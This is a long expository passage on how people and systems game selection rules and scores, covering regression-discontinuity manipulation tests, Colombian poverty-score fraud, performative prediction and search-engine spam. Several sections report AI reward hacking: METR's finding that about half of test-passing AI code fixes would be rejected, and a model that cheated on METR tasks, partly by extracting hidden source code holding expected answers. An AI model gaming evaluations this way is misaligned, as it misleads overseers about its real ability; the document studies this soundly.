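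METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is an audit of this kind. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to check AI systems' fixes for real problems in open-source software. The goal is code that a project's maintainers would want to use. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. This is a large gap between the accepted set and the intended set, but much of it may consist of honest attempts at a fix rather than gaming. METR also points out that the AI systems, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance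 to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would.

METR's adjustment accounts for judges' mistakes, which affect every audit. If a reviewer wrongly fails 5% of good items and overlooks 20% of bad ones, a measured failure rate of 15% corresponds to a true rate of about 13%, and a perfect accepted set would still have a measured failure rate of 5%. Having two people judge some of the same items separately shows roughly how noisy the judgements are, but it won't reveal a foil that both of them wrongly pass.

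An audit of accepted items also doesn't measure how many people a rule wrongly turns away. The club's refinement doubled wrongful rejections from 30 to 60, and the club could have found this only by sampling rejected applications. When a system ranks items, its owner may need to sample views instead of items. If 2% of videos fail the goal but account for 30% of viewing, a random sample of videos will understate the problem.

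### Looking for a jump at the cut-off

A second method uses only the scores. People who can control their score have a reason to stop as soon as they pass, so unusually many scores just above the cut-off and unusually few just below it suggest that some people have adjusted their scores.

Economists developed a formal test for a related purpose. They often estimate a programme's effect by comparing people just above its cut-off with people just below. This method, called regression discontinuity, can go wrong if people choose which side of the cut-off they fall on. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, imagines a doctor who randomly assigns heart patients to two waiting rooms and plans to give a drug to those in room A and a placebo to those in room B. If some patients learn of the plan and switch rooms, room A will be crowded.

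The test looks for the same crowding in a distribution of scores:

1. Draw a histogram with narrow bars, none of which straddles the cut-off.
2. Smooth the bars on each side separately, giving most weight to those nearest the cut-off.
3. Estimate the height of the distribution just above the cut-off, f₊, and just below it, f₋.
4. Calculate θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋ and check whether it differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

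If the distribution is 50% higher just above the cut-off than just below, θ is about 0.41. McCrary tried the test on elections to the US House of Representatives and found no jump at 50% of the vote, as he had expected. He did find strong evidence of manipulation in roll-call votes within the House, where members can see how the others vote and make deals.

A jump shows that people have adjusted their scores, but not that the rule has let in the wrong people. In the earlier example with 100 applicants, a cut-off of 60 led everyone from 40 to 59 to move up to exactly 60. That left nobody in that range and 21 people at 60, including the one already there. A cut-off of 80 produces the same pattern, with 21 people at 80 and nobody from 60 to 79. However, 20 of the 21 people at 60 are foils, while all 21 at 80 are qualified.

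The test can also miss manipulation. McCrary gives the example of a summer school for pupils who fail an exam. If teachers raise the marks of some pupils the school would harm, and lower the marks of an equal number it would help, the changes cancel out and there is no jump at the pass mark. He also distinguishes complete control over a score from partial control, where luck still plays a part. Applicants who can add roughly 20 points but can't aim for an exact total will spread out above the cut-off instead of gathering at it.

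The test assumes a continuous score, but many real scores are whole numbers. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) argues that this assumption is hard to justify in most applications. A later addition to McCrary's test, described in *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021), is simpler and compares the number of cases just above the cut-off with the number just below. For example, 30 applicants might score one point above the cut-off and 14 one point below. If both sides were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. But if the distribution is steep at that point, the two sides aren't equally likely even when everyone is honest.

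A negative result does not prove that a rule is sound, because with few data even a large jump can fail to reach statistical significance. Fitzgerald (2024) makes this point in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*. He re-examined 45 cut-offs from 36 published studies, and in over 44% of them the data could not rule out a jump of 50%. He proposes deciding in advance how large a jump would be negligible, then testing whether the real one is smaller. For example, if the estimate of θ is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.25, the ordinary test finds no significant jump. But the 90% interval, which Fitzgerald's procedure uses for a 5% error rate, runs from a fall of 27% to a rise of 67%, so the owner has learned very little.

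### Colombia's poverty score

From 1994 to 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed households and gave each family a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance, so gaming should show up as scores crowded just below the threshold. Municipal officials received the scoring formula some time after July 1997. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed the records of about 18 million people.

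| Year of interview | Estimated drop in the distribution at 47 |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 0.033 |
| 1997 | 0.024 |
| 1998 | 0.868 |
| 1999 | 1.209 |
| 2001 | 1.683 |
| 2003 | 1.547 |

The estimates appear to be in percentage points of the people interviewed. Those up to 1997 are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and all the later ones are highly significant. Camacho and Conover also checked whether the formula itself could cause the drop. The formula allows about 16 billion combinations of answers, and the number of combinations that produce each score changes smoothly at 47.

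Most of the gaming detected was falsification. In one municipality, officials recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. These people lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, about 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month, and 97% of them scored below 47. The recorded scores usually matched what the formula gives for the recorded answers, so whoever lowered the scores had mostly done so by changing the answers.

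Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, a third as many as should have qualified. They do not divide this total between officials who falsified records and households that misled interviewers. They mention stories of families hiding possessions or borrowing children, but consider the pattern typical of changes made centrally, during or after data entry. In the journal version, Camacho and Conover (2011) attribute the sudden drop at the threshold to "corrupt behavior".

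Behaviour closer to gaming happened earlier, when many people thought that an interview was enough to qualify for benefits. Municipalities could decide when to hold interviews, so many local politicians arranged large numbers of them around elections. Camacho and Conover describe this as strategic but not necessarily corrupt. It left no trace at the threshold score of 47. A test that looked only at the threshold would also have missed the 45,000 people with a score of 31, but a search for repeated answers found them. Investigators should therefore look for other signs of copying as well as bunching, then read individual records to check whether the facts in them are true.

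### Comparing the score with an independent measure

Camacho and Conover also had poverty scores calculated from national household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003. These surveys included similar questions but were not used to decide who received benefits, so nobody had a reason to distort the answers. The survey scores showed no drop at 47, and they rose over the decade as the economy grew, while the official scores fell. If a score and an independent measure of the same thing move in opposite directions, something other than the goal is probably driving the score.

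The comparison can also show what behaviour causes a jump. French firms have extra legal duties once they reach 50 employees, and tax records show unusually many firms with exactly 49. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* reports that this peak appears in the sizes employers declare for tax but not in sizes reconstructed from individual social security records. If employers were avoiding the duties by not hiring, the peak would appear in both. The paper concludes that a large proportion of employers misstate their size, so this is mainly a case of false reporting.

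Even a measure taken in good faith can mislead if its precision changes. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, June 2026) simulated markets of 80 firms that learn by trial and error how close to a legal limit to operate. It compared an ambiguous rule with one that a computer can check, and measured the share of firms just inside the limit using both the firms' actual conduct and the signal that the regulator sees.

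| Share of firms just inside the limit | Ambiguous rule | Computable rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual conduct | 0.367 | 0.411 | +0.044 |
| Regulator's signal | 0.281 | 0.403 | +0.122 |

Firms moved closer to the limit under the clearer rule, but the signal exaggerated the change almost threefold because it had previously been too noisy to show how many firms were already near the limit. A regulator who saw only the signal would have blamed the new rule for behaviour that mostly preceded it. The data come from a simulation that uses assumed costs and profits for each strategy, not estimates from a real industry, so they show that the mechanism can occur, but not how often it does.

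Sometimes a rule's owner knows that many accepted items are suspect and has to decide how to count them. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. On its standard setup, METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated.

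| How METR counts the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |
| Leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

How the suspect attempts are counted changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20, and METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Leaving these attempts out left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it is not a neutral compromise. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model's ability, since a system that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it without cheating. Some of the behaviour, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, was closer to breaking in than to gaming in Hill's sense.

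METR therefore relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores to judge that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so they were not fully independent. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

An independent measure is useful only while nobody has a reason to influence it. If Colombia had allocated benefits by the household surveys, people would soon have had the same reasons to falsify them. The measure also has to cover the same people over the same period as the rule. The 1997 survey included only about 9,000 urban households, enough to show the general shape of the distribution but not what happened in a single town.

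### Comparing results before and after a rule change

Gaming that depends on a particular feature of a rule should decrease when the owner changes that feature. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues studied the Regents Examinations, which New York high school pupils must pass to graduate. Scoring was decentralised, and scores just below important cut-offs were systematically manipulated upwards until a series of reforms ended the practice.

 

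The reforms also allowed the researchers to estimate the manipulation's effects. An inflated score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by roughly 10. Falsified scores can therefore help some pupils, which a count of manipulated scores would not show.

Comparing results before and after a rule change can mislead because other things change at the same time. Owners also tend to revise a rule after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better anyway. If possible, the owner should apply the new rule to a random half of the items and keep the old one for the rest. This removes both problems, but a short trial may end before adversaries have learned the new rule.

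A change is hard to interpret without such a comparison, as Colombia's second poverty census shows. The government began the census in 2003 with a new questionnaire, a secret formula and limits on interviews before elections in some municipalities. If manipulation fell, it would be hard to tell which of the three was responsible. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study that documents manipulation by individuals in the second census, so the problem did not disappear.

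Gaming may also move to another criterion. To check for this, the owner has to count every kind of failure, including those the refinement was not meant to prevent. Suppose the 400-item samples came from a large club that had tightened its attendance rule, and the reviewer had recorded the cause of each failure.

| Cause of failure | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
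| Five-minute visits | 40 | 8 | −8.0 ± 3.2 |
| Anything else | 20 | 36 | +4.0 ± 3.5 |
| All failures | 60 | 44 | −4.0 ± 4.7 |

A panel that counted only five-minute visits would report a fall of 80%, but total failures fell by only 27%, and perhaps not at all, because other failures increased. Removing some members automatically makes everyone else a larger share of those who remain, but this would raise the share of other failures only from 5% to about 5.4%, and the sample shows 9%. The panel should read those 36 applications. If many of them rely on recommendations from members whom the applicant took to dinner, applicants are probably now gaming the recommendations instead of the visits.

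The simulation by He shows the same pattern. When the regulator responded to harm or crowding by updating the limit and the audit rate, the share of firms just inside the limit changed by only −0.002, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.003, because many firms moved to the new limit. Harm to consumers fell slightly, from 0.202 to 0.194 on the model's scale, so a regulator who measured only crowding would have missed a small benefit.

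Another version of the simulated regulator combined the updates with partly random audits and an outcome check that triggered an intervention when there were signs of actual harm. With the same expected number of audits, harm fell to 0.177 and the share of firms near the limit to 0.380. In a smaller set of runs, removing the outcome check raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the randomness raised it only to 0.179. Even with both, the share of firms using the strategy He calls a loophole shift was slightly higher than under the fixed computable rule (0.126 compared with 0.114). He adds that the outcome check works best when the regulator can observe the harm well enough to act on it.

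## Whether refining the rule can close the gap

Hill's first two hypotheses are false if read literally. A rule that accepts no one has no foils, and a rule that accepts everyone turns away nobody the club wants. A club can avoid both kinds of error at once if it can list everyone it wants. For example, a club that wants only its twelve founders can admit people by name, and an outsider can then get in only by lying about who he is.

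A list is no use to a club that wants to admit people it hasn't met. The serious version of Hill's claim is that any rule that has to judge items nobody has seen yet, and accept most of the intended set, will always make some mistakes, and that an adversary can cause some of them on purpose. Such a rule can't avoid foils by rejecting nearly everyone, or wrongful rejections by accepting nearly everyone. Success on past cases doesn't refute the claim. If no two past applications were identical, a panel can get every one of them right by listing each with the correct verdict, and still not know how to judge the next.

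The arguments for the serious claim rest on very different premises, and several of them apply to some selection rules but not to others.

### Identical records

An item's record is all the information the rule uses about it. Suppose two applicants have the same record and the club wants only one of them. A deterministic rule must accept both or reject both, so it makes one mistake either way. Randomizing doesn't reduce the expected number of mistakes. A rule that accepts this record with probability p admits the unwanted applicant with probability p and rejects the wanted one with probability 1 − p, so the expected number is still one.

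This can happen whenever the record leaves out something that matters, even without an adversary. The panel will naturally respond by adding a criterion on which the two applicants differ. That works until the unwanted applicant finds that membership is worth what it takes to acquire the new feature.

Copying can also make a good criterion useless. Suppose 100 applicants share a record and the club wants 90 of them. Other people then start copying the record, and the club wants none of them.

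| Copiers | Share wanted at this record | Mistakes if the club accepts it | Mistakes if the club rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 | 90 |
| 40 | 64% | 50 | 90 |
| 80 | 50% | 90 | 90 |
| 120 | 41% | 130 | 90 |

Once there are more than 80 copiers, the club makes fewer mistakes by rejecting everyone with this record, including the 90 people it wants. If losing a wanted member does five times as much harm as admitting a foil, the club should keep accepting the record until there are 440 copiers.

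Suppose 120 people are copying, and the panel decides to also require a letter from a local business. Of the original 100 applicants, 85 already have such a letter, including 80 whom the club wants and five whom it doesn't. At first the refinement works, because the club accepts 85 people and wants 94% of them. But if all 120 copiers then obtain letters, the club accepts 205 people and wants only 39% of them. That share is slightly lower than before the refinement, and the club has also lost ten members it wanted.

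The argument fails where unwanted people lack the means to copy the features the rule checks, which is why the cut-off of 80 in the earlier example made no errors. The argument also fails where people can acquire a feature only by becoming what the club wants, as with a first-aid certificate from a strict examiner.

### Screens for programs

Even a rule that can see everything about an item may be unable to judge it. This is the position of a screen that reads a computer program and has to decide what the program will do. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, showed that no such screen can recognise every virus, by which he meant a program that infects other programs. His argument has four steps:

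1. Suppose somebody has written a detector, D, that reads any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus.
2. Write a program, CV, that runs D on CV's own text.
3. Make CV do the opposite of what D predicts. If the answer is "virus", CV infects nothing. If the answer is "not a virus", CV infects another program.
4. Whichever answer D gives about CV is wrong, so D cannot exist.

Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, reaches the same conclusion from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can solve this problem for every program. Evans takes any program P, redirects its writes to temporary files so that it can't infect anything, and adds an instruction at the end that infects a file. The modified program infects a file only if P finishes, so a perfect virus detector would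 solve the halting problem and therefore can't exist.

Rice's theorem, which Evans cites, extends this result from infection to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. If a program that runs for ever without doing anything lacks the property, then some other program Q has it. For any program P, we can build a program that runs P silently and then behaves like Q. This new program has the property exactly when P finishes, so anyone who could always detect the property could solve the halting problem. If the program that runs for ever has the property, the same argument works with a Q that lacks it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, so a screen can easily check that a program has fewer than 1,000 lines.

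These results show that every screen that always gives an answer will be wrong about some program, but not how often or in which direction. Evans points out that a detector that calls everything a virus never misses one. Other screens that err in only one direction are more useful. Evans notes that a program always finishes if none of its instructions jumps back to an earlier one. A screen that accepts only such programs will never admit one that runs for ever, though it will reject many that would have finished. For this goal, Hill's first hypothesis is false even of a rule that accepts some programs.

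Undecidability also doesn't affect the club's form. There are 1,048,576 ways to answer 20 yes-or-no questions, and the panel could in principle write a verdict for each. Any mistakes would come from different people giving the same answers, not from a limit on computation. Real computers are finite too, so in theory one could run a program until it finished or the computer returned to an earlier state. But even 16 kilobytes of memory can be in 2^131,072 states, a number with more than 39,000 digits, so this method is impractical.

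Cohen also made the more practical observation that a detector can catch any particular virus, but a virus writer can then evade that detector. If the detector looks for the line 1234567 at the start of a file, the writer can change the line to 123456. Refining the rule can therefore deal with every foil the panel knows about, but an adversary who knows the refined rule can prepare another. Cohen expected viruses and defences to coexist, with each defence stopping only some viruses.

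### The difficulty of finding the best rule

Even where a good rule exists, the panel has to find it. With 40 kinds of applicant, there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, ways to decide which kinds to accept. When each kind has a price and applicants pay only the difference to move from one kind to another, Hardt and colleagues can reduce the search to finding a single cut-off. They extend the method to cases where people can choose the easiest of several ways to change, such as spending either money or time, but the number of cut-off combinations to try grows quickly. With 1,000 examples, there are about a million combinations for two ways of changing and about 10³⁰ for ten.

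Hardt and colleagues prove that, for costs in general, getting very close to the strategic maximum is NP-hard. This means that an efficient method for doing so would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found an efficient method. The result holds even if Jury knows which applicants are wanted, and even if the costs behave like distances, so that a change costs the same in both directions and making it in stages never costs less than making it directly. The result rules out only a very close approximation, since the permitted error shrinks as the population grows.

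Panels usually change a rule one step at a time and keep each change that helps, rather than searching through all possible rules. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, studied this kind of search in Hardt and colleagues' model. Jury may change her verdict on one kind of item at a time, and a rule is a local optimum if no single such change would make her more accurate. The search must end, because there are finitely many rules and each change is an improvement. But the researchers prove that finding a local optimum is PLS-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a group of local search problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution.

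The proof uses small groups of items, each containing a wanted item and a more common unwanted item that can copy it. If Jury accepts the wanted item, the unwanted one copies it, and she makes more mistakes than if she had rejected both. She can still admit the wanted item by accepting a third item, also unwanted, that the wanted item can imitate but the copier can't. Several groups share these third items, so each verdict changes the value of others, and a panel that makes one change at a time may have to revisit its decisions repeatedly.

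These worst-case results don't show that a gap must remain, because a perfect rule could exist but be hard to find. A club with four yes-or-no criteria has 16 possible applicant records and 65,536 possible rules, so it can try every rule.

### Whether repeated refinement settles down

A panel may instead refit its rule every year to the latest results. In the earlier example, 90 wanted people have a record that 120 unwanted people could copy. The panel accepts the record in the first year, and the unwanted people copy it. Only 41% of the people with the record are now wanted, so the panel rejects them all in the second year. Nobody then has a reason to copy, so the wanted share returns to 90% and the panel accepts the record again. If the panel can find out how good the rejected applicants were, it will alternate between accepting and rejecting the record forever.

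Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that change the thing they predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Their framework also covers people who change their features to satisfy a rule. It distinguishes two things that a rule-writer might hope for:

- A **stable** rule is the best fit to the data that appear when the rule is in use, so refitting leaves it unchanged.
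- An **optimal** rule has the lowest error of any rule, once everyone's response to it is taken into account.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable rule if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can move when the rule changes by one unit, γ measures how strongly the loss (the penalty for errors) curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the rule or the data change. Each round of refitting multiplies the distance from the stable rule by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance by a factor of more than a thousand.

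If the ratio reaches 1, or if the loss lacks the required shape, refitting may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the rule predicts at least ½ and 1 whenever it predicts less, so refitting alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The club's panel has the same problem because the copiers all react at once when its verdict changes. The theorem requires gradual responses, and *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) identifies this requirement as the main difference from models that work out what each person would gain by changing. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that even when refitting converges, it reaches the stable rule only in the limit, so in practice people stop when the changes become small enough.

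A stable rule isn't always a good one. In the earlier cut-off example, a panel that starts at 60 and refits the cut-off to each year's results will stop at 70 and admit ten foils, although a cut-off of 80 would admit none. The people bunched at 70 include 11 who are qualified and 10 who aren't, so a higher cut-off looks worse on that year's results. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for a suitable loss, stable and optimal rules are close together when people respond only weakly. When people respond strongly, a panel may settle on a rule that is far from the best one.

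Where refitting fails to find a stable rule, finding one by another method can also be hard. Anagnostides and colleagues show that once the ratio εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, the problem is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing alone. They leave open whether this holds in Hardt and colleagues' original game, and suspect the problem may be easier there.

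### Scores that are safe to maximise

A selection rule often serves as a score that somebody tries to raise, as when an employer pays a recruiter by the number of applicants accepted. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when raising such a score, a proxy for the true goal, can never make things worse. They call a proxy hackable if one course of action can score higher on it than another while serving the true goal less well. Otherwise, the proxy is unhackable.

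They give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values all three rooms equally. If the robot earns one point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable, because a higher score never means fewer clean rooms. But if it earns a point only for the attic, it scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both other rooms. In this setting, leaving things out of a score is safe as long as together they matter less than any single thing included.

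The definition can be applied to pass-or-fail rules by giving each accepted item a score of 1 and each wanted item a true value of 1, with 0 for all others. The rule is hackable if replacing a rejected item with an accepted one can lower the true value, which requires a wanted item that the rule rejects and an unwanted item that it accepts. These requirements are Hill's first two hypotheses, so a pass-or-fail rule is hackable exactly when both are true of it. A rule that errs in only one direction, like the screen that accepts only programs without backward jumps, is unhackable as long as people compare single items.

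This safety disappears when people compare mixtures. Suppose a club's rule accepts every applicant the club wants and rejects the rest. Any group's acceptance rate then equals its share of wanted people, so a recruiter can't raise one without raising the other. Now suppose the rule also rejects some wanted people because they lack paperwork. Everyone from a choir is wanted but rejected for this reason, so the choir's acceptance rate is 0%. Half of the people from a careers fair are wanted and accepted, and the rest are unwanted and rejected. A recruiter who wants the highest acceptance rate will go to the fair, although the choir has twice the share of wanted people.

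Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for reinforcement learning. If a program can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all strategies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rates every strategy the same. Limiting the comparison to strategies that score close to the maximum doesn't remove the problem. But if the program can choose only from a finite list of strategies that don't all lead to the same behaviour, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

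The definition is deliberately strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if it conflicts with the goal only by giving a low score to some very good behaviour that no search would ever find. As Skalse and colleagues point out, a program learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. A hackable proxy can therefore work well for years. The theorem shows that a score that differs from the goal can conflict with it somewhere, but it doesn't show that anyone will find the conflict.

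### Blocking one exploit at a time

Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what their designers intend, have a more direct argument against refinement. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, describes what happens when designers forbid a bad way that a system has found to raise its score. The system's next-best option is often very similar but just outside the prohibition. If a system's goal is to make people happy and its designers forbid it to give them heroin, it may find another drug that works in much the same way. Similarly, if the club requires its five-minute visitors to stay for half an hour, they may stay for 31 minutes and look at their phones.

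The entry gives three conditions under which designers should expect this:

- **Search.** Something looks for alternatives that achieve the same end, as a determined applicant or an optimising program does.
- **A rich domain.** There are too many similar options for the designers to describe them all. Tic-tac-toe fails this condition, because anyone can check all nine squares.
- **No exact test of value.** The designers can't state precisely what they want. Chess is rich enough, but its rules define exactly which final positions are wins, so programmers don't have to go on patching a definition of winning.

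The entry recommends listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. The club could publish the jobs that count as helping, such as serving food or stacking chairs for at least two hours. This leaves applicants less room to find a substitute for real help, but the club would also reject a helper it would be glad to have, such as one who ran the events' website at night.

The strongest reason for doubt is that a good refinement may cover more than the case that prompted it. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether a system that has seen enough patches could infer the others that people would want, and leaves the question open. A reply to the same post argues that people who patch today's systems know them well enough to write patches that are at least partly general. On the other side, another commenter cites Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which repeatedly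 found a similar strategy in a naval wargame after the rules changed.

Whether refining the rule can close the gap depends largely on how far each patch generalises. If every patch removes half of the remaining exploits, ten patches leave about 0.1% of them. If every patch removes only one exploit out of 10,000, ten patches leave 99.9%. A rule-writer can estimate which case is closer to their own by checking how many foils found after a refinement are close variants of earlier ones. Arbital's *Patch resistance* uses the term "patch-resistant" to warn that simple fixes will probably fail, not to claim that a problem has no solution.

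### Searching harder for a high score

*Goodhart's Curse* credits the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with the term in its title. The term combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, which is the tendency of the best-scoring option to disappoint, as in the regressional case. The combined claim is that someone who maximises a proxy will tend to find items whose scores are too high, even without trying to deceive anybody.

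This is not always harmful. Suppose quality and measurement error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, and somebody picks the item with the highest score. On average, the item picked from 10 has a true quality 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the item picked from 1,000 is 2.3 above it. The score overstates the item's quality by the same 1.1 or 2.3 on average, so the larger search finds a better item even though its score is more inflated.

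Suppose one item in 1,000 is a foil that outscores every honest item and has a true quality 5 standard deviations below the mean. A search of 10 items includes a foil about 1% of the time, so the average quality of the chosen item hardly changes. A search of 1,000 includes one 63% of the time, and the average falls from 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, without foils, to 2.3 below it. The proxy is the same in both searches, so a rule that worked for a small club may fail on a large platform that picks the highest scorers from a million items.

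*The reverse Goodhart problem* objects that we can't tell from mathematics alone which way a proxy will fail. For any proxy U and goal V, there is a mirror-image goal, 2U − V. Whenever the proxy overrates an item relative to V, it underrates that item relative to the mirror goal. For example, an item with a score of 10 and a true value of 7 has a mirror value of 13. Anyone who expects high scores to disappoint is therefore assuming something about real goals. For a selection rule, adversaries provide a reason for that assumption. People who would fail an honest assessment have to look for ways the score is too generous, and nobody has a similar reason to build excellent items that score badly.

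*All I know is Goodhart* argues that designers can also reduce or remove the effect by using what they know about their own errors. In the numerical example, an honest item almost never scores above 6, so the owner could set aside every item that does. But someone building foils on purpose can aim for 5.9, which is still well above the 4.6 that the best of 1,000 honest items would typically score.

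### Goals that become clear only when a foil appears

So far the intended set has been fixed, even if nobody could describe it completely. The designers' dismay in Hill's third hypothesis suggests that a goal can be less settled. Suppose the club says it wants people who help run its events. One applicant helps at ten events, works hard at all of them, and sells insurance to the guests throughout. He satisfies the rule and even the stated goal, yet the panel is appalled. It had never said members shouldn't sell things, because the question had never come up.

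The panel may always have wanted members who don't treat guests as customers, without having said so. If so, the insurance seller was a foil from the start, and the panel learned something about its own goal from his application. But the next applicant may hand out leaflets for a local hospice, and the panel may split four to three. There may have been no fact about what the club wanted until the panel voted. In that case, a rule written before the vote couldn't have been certain to match the goal, because part of the goal didn't exist yet.

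The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term open texture to describe how general words clearly apply to some cases but leave doubt about others that the rule's writers didn't foresee. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a child's toy car. Definitions in computing have the same weakness. A compiler is a program that translates code for a computer to run. Cohen's definition of a virus covers a compiler when it compiles a new version of itself, even though this is legitimate. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages. It might be malware, or the computer's owner might have installed it for that purpose.

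Disagreement among the judges limits how much refining the rule can help, and the panel can measure that limit. Suppose two members independently judge the same applications and differ on 10% of them. The rule must disagree with one of the two members in each of those cases, so its average rate of disagreement with them can't be lower than 5%. Adding criteria can't bring the rate below that until the members settle what they want.

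Hill's third hypothesis goes further, because it is meant to hold for any prospect, however constrained the system. The cocktail bar is a counterexample, because a seventeen-year-old with money can't make himself old enough by changing other facts about his life. Knowing the rule also doesn't help under a strategy-proof procedure, where nobody gains by misreporting what they want. The hypothesis is much more plausible for web pages, essays and programs, which their authors can change in many ways without saying anything false.

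### Where each argument applies

Hill's hypotheses are false as universal claims. The first two are both likely to hold when a rule has to accept most of what its owner wants and relies on features that unwanted people can easily copy. A rule-writer can use the table below to check which of the arguments apply to a particular rule.

| Argument | Premises | What follows | Where a premise fails |
|---|---|---|---|
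| Identical records | Wanted and unwanted items can end up with the same record, and copying costs less than acceptance is worth | Every rule makes mistakes, and with enough copiers it is best to reject wanted items too | Unwanted people can't afford the feature, or can get it only by improving |
| Undecidability | The goal concerns what arbitrary programs do, and the screen always gives an answer | The screen is wrong about some program | The form has finitely many possible answers, or the screen accepts only programs of a simple, checkable kind |
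| Hardness | There are many kinds of item, and the costs of changing have no simple structure | Nobody knows an efficient way to find the best rule, or even one that no single change would improve | Every item has a price and people pay the difference, or there are few enough rules to try them all |
| Repeated refitting | A small change in the rule causes a large change in the items that people submit | The rule may swing back and forth for ever | People respond weakly and gradually, though the stable rule may still not be the best |
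| Hackable scores | The score ranks some options differently from the goal, and any mixture of actions is possible | Some change raises the score and lowers the true value | There is a finite list of options and a suitable score, or nobody finds the harmful change |
| Nearest unblocked strategy | Someone searches a rich domain, and the designers have no exact test of value | A close substitute replaces each forbidden exploit | The designers can check every option, or each patch covers many exploits |
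| Goodhart's curse | The search reaches items that the score overrates severely | Searching harder can produce worse items | The errors are small and similar everywhere, or the owner can recognise scores that are too good to be true |
| Vagueness | The designers settle part of the goal only when they see a case | No rule written in advance is certain to match the goal | The goal is complete and exact, like the definition of a win in chess |

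## Search engine ranking and its manipulation

Web search meets most of the conditions under which refining a rule is likely to leave a gap. Authors can change almost anything on their pages, people can write any number of pages, and nobody has an exact test of whether a page is good. Search companies have nevertheless refined their rules for about thirty years. The intended set is the pages that would serve the person searching, and the accepted set is in practice the ten or so pages at the top, because few people look past the first page of results.

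### Word counts and hidden text

Search engines in the mid-1990s ranked pages largely by the words in them. A page that mentioned cameras often was probably about cameras, so the word count was a fair proxy for relevance as long as authors wrote for human readers. Authors who wanted more visitors then repeated popular words hundreds of times. Some used white text on a white background, which the engine counted but readers never saw, and Hill gives this as an example of gaming. Shoppers who look online for an exact make, model and material find offers for inferior items instead.

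One fix was to make repetition pay less. In BM25, a ranking formula that Stephen Robertson and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a word that appears n times on a page of average length contributes in proportion to

2.2n / (n + 1.2),

if the formula's main constant has its usual value of 1.2. One mention counts as 1, ten count as 1.96 and a hundred as 2.17. No number of mentions can count for more than 2.2, so an author gains almost nothing by going from ten to a hundred. They can still add ninety different words, though, so search companies also wrote programs to detect text that readers can't see, and banned it in their published guidelines.

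A search company has two rules. Its ranking algorithm determines which pages reach the top, and its spam policy lists what the company forbids. Hidden white text was gaming in Hill's sense while only the algorithm existed. Once the policy banned it, it became a plain violation, like the borrowed identity card at the bar.

### Links and link farms

Authors control their own words but have less control over who links to them. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, the founders of Google, proposed scoring pages by their links, with a formula called PageRank. A link counts for more if it comes from a page with a high score, and for less if that page links to many others:

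PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

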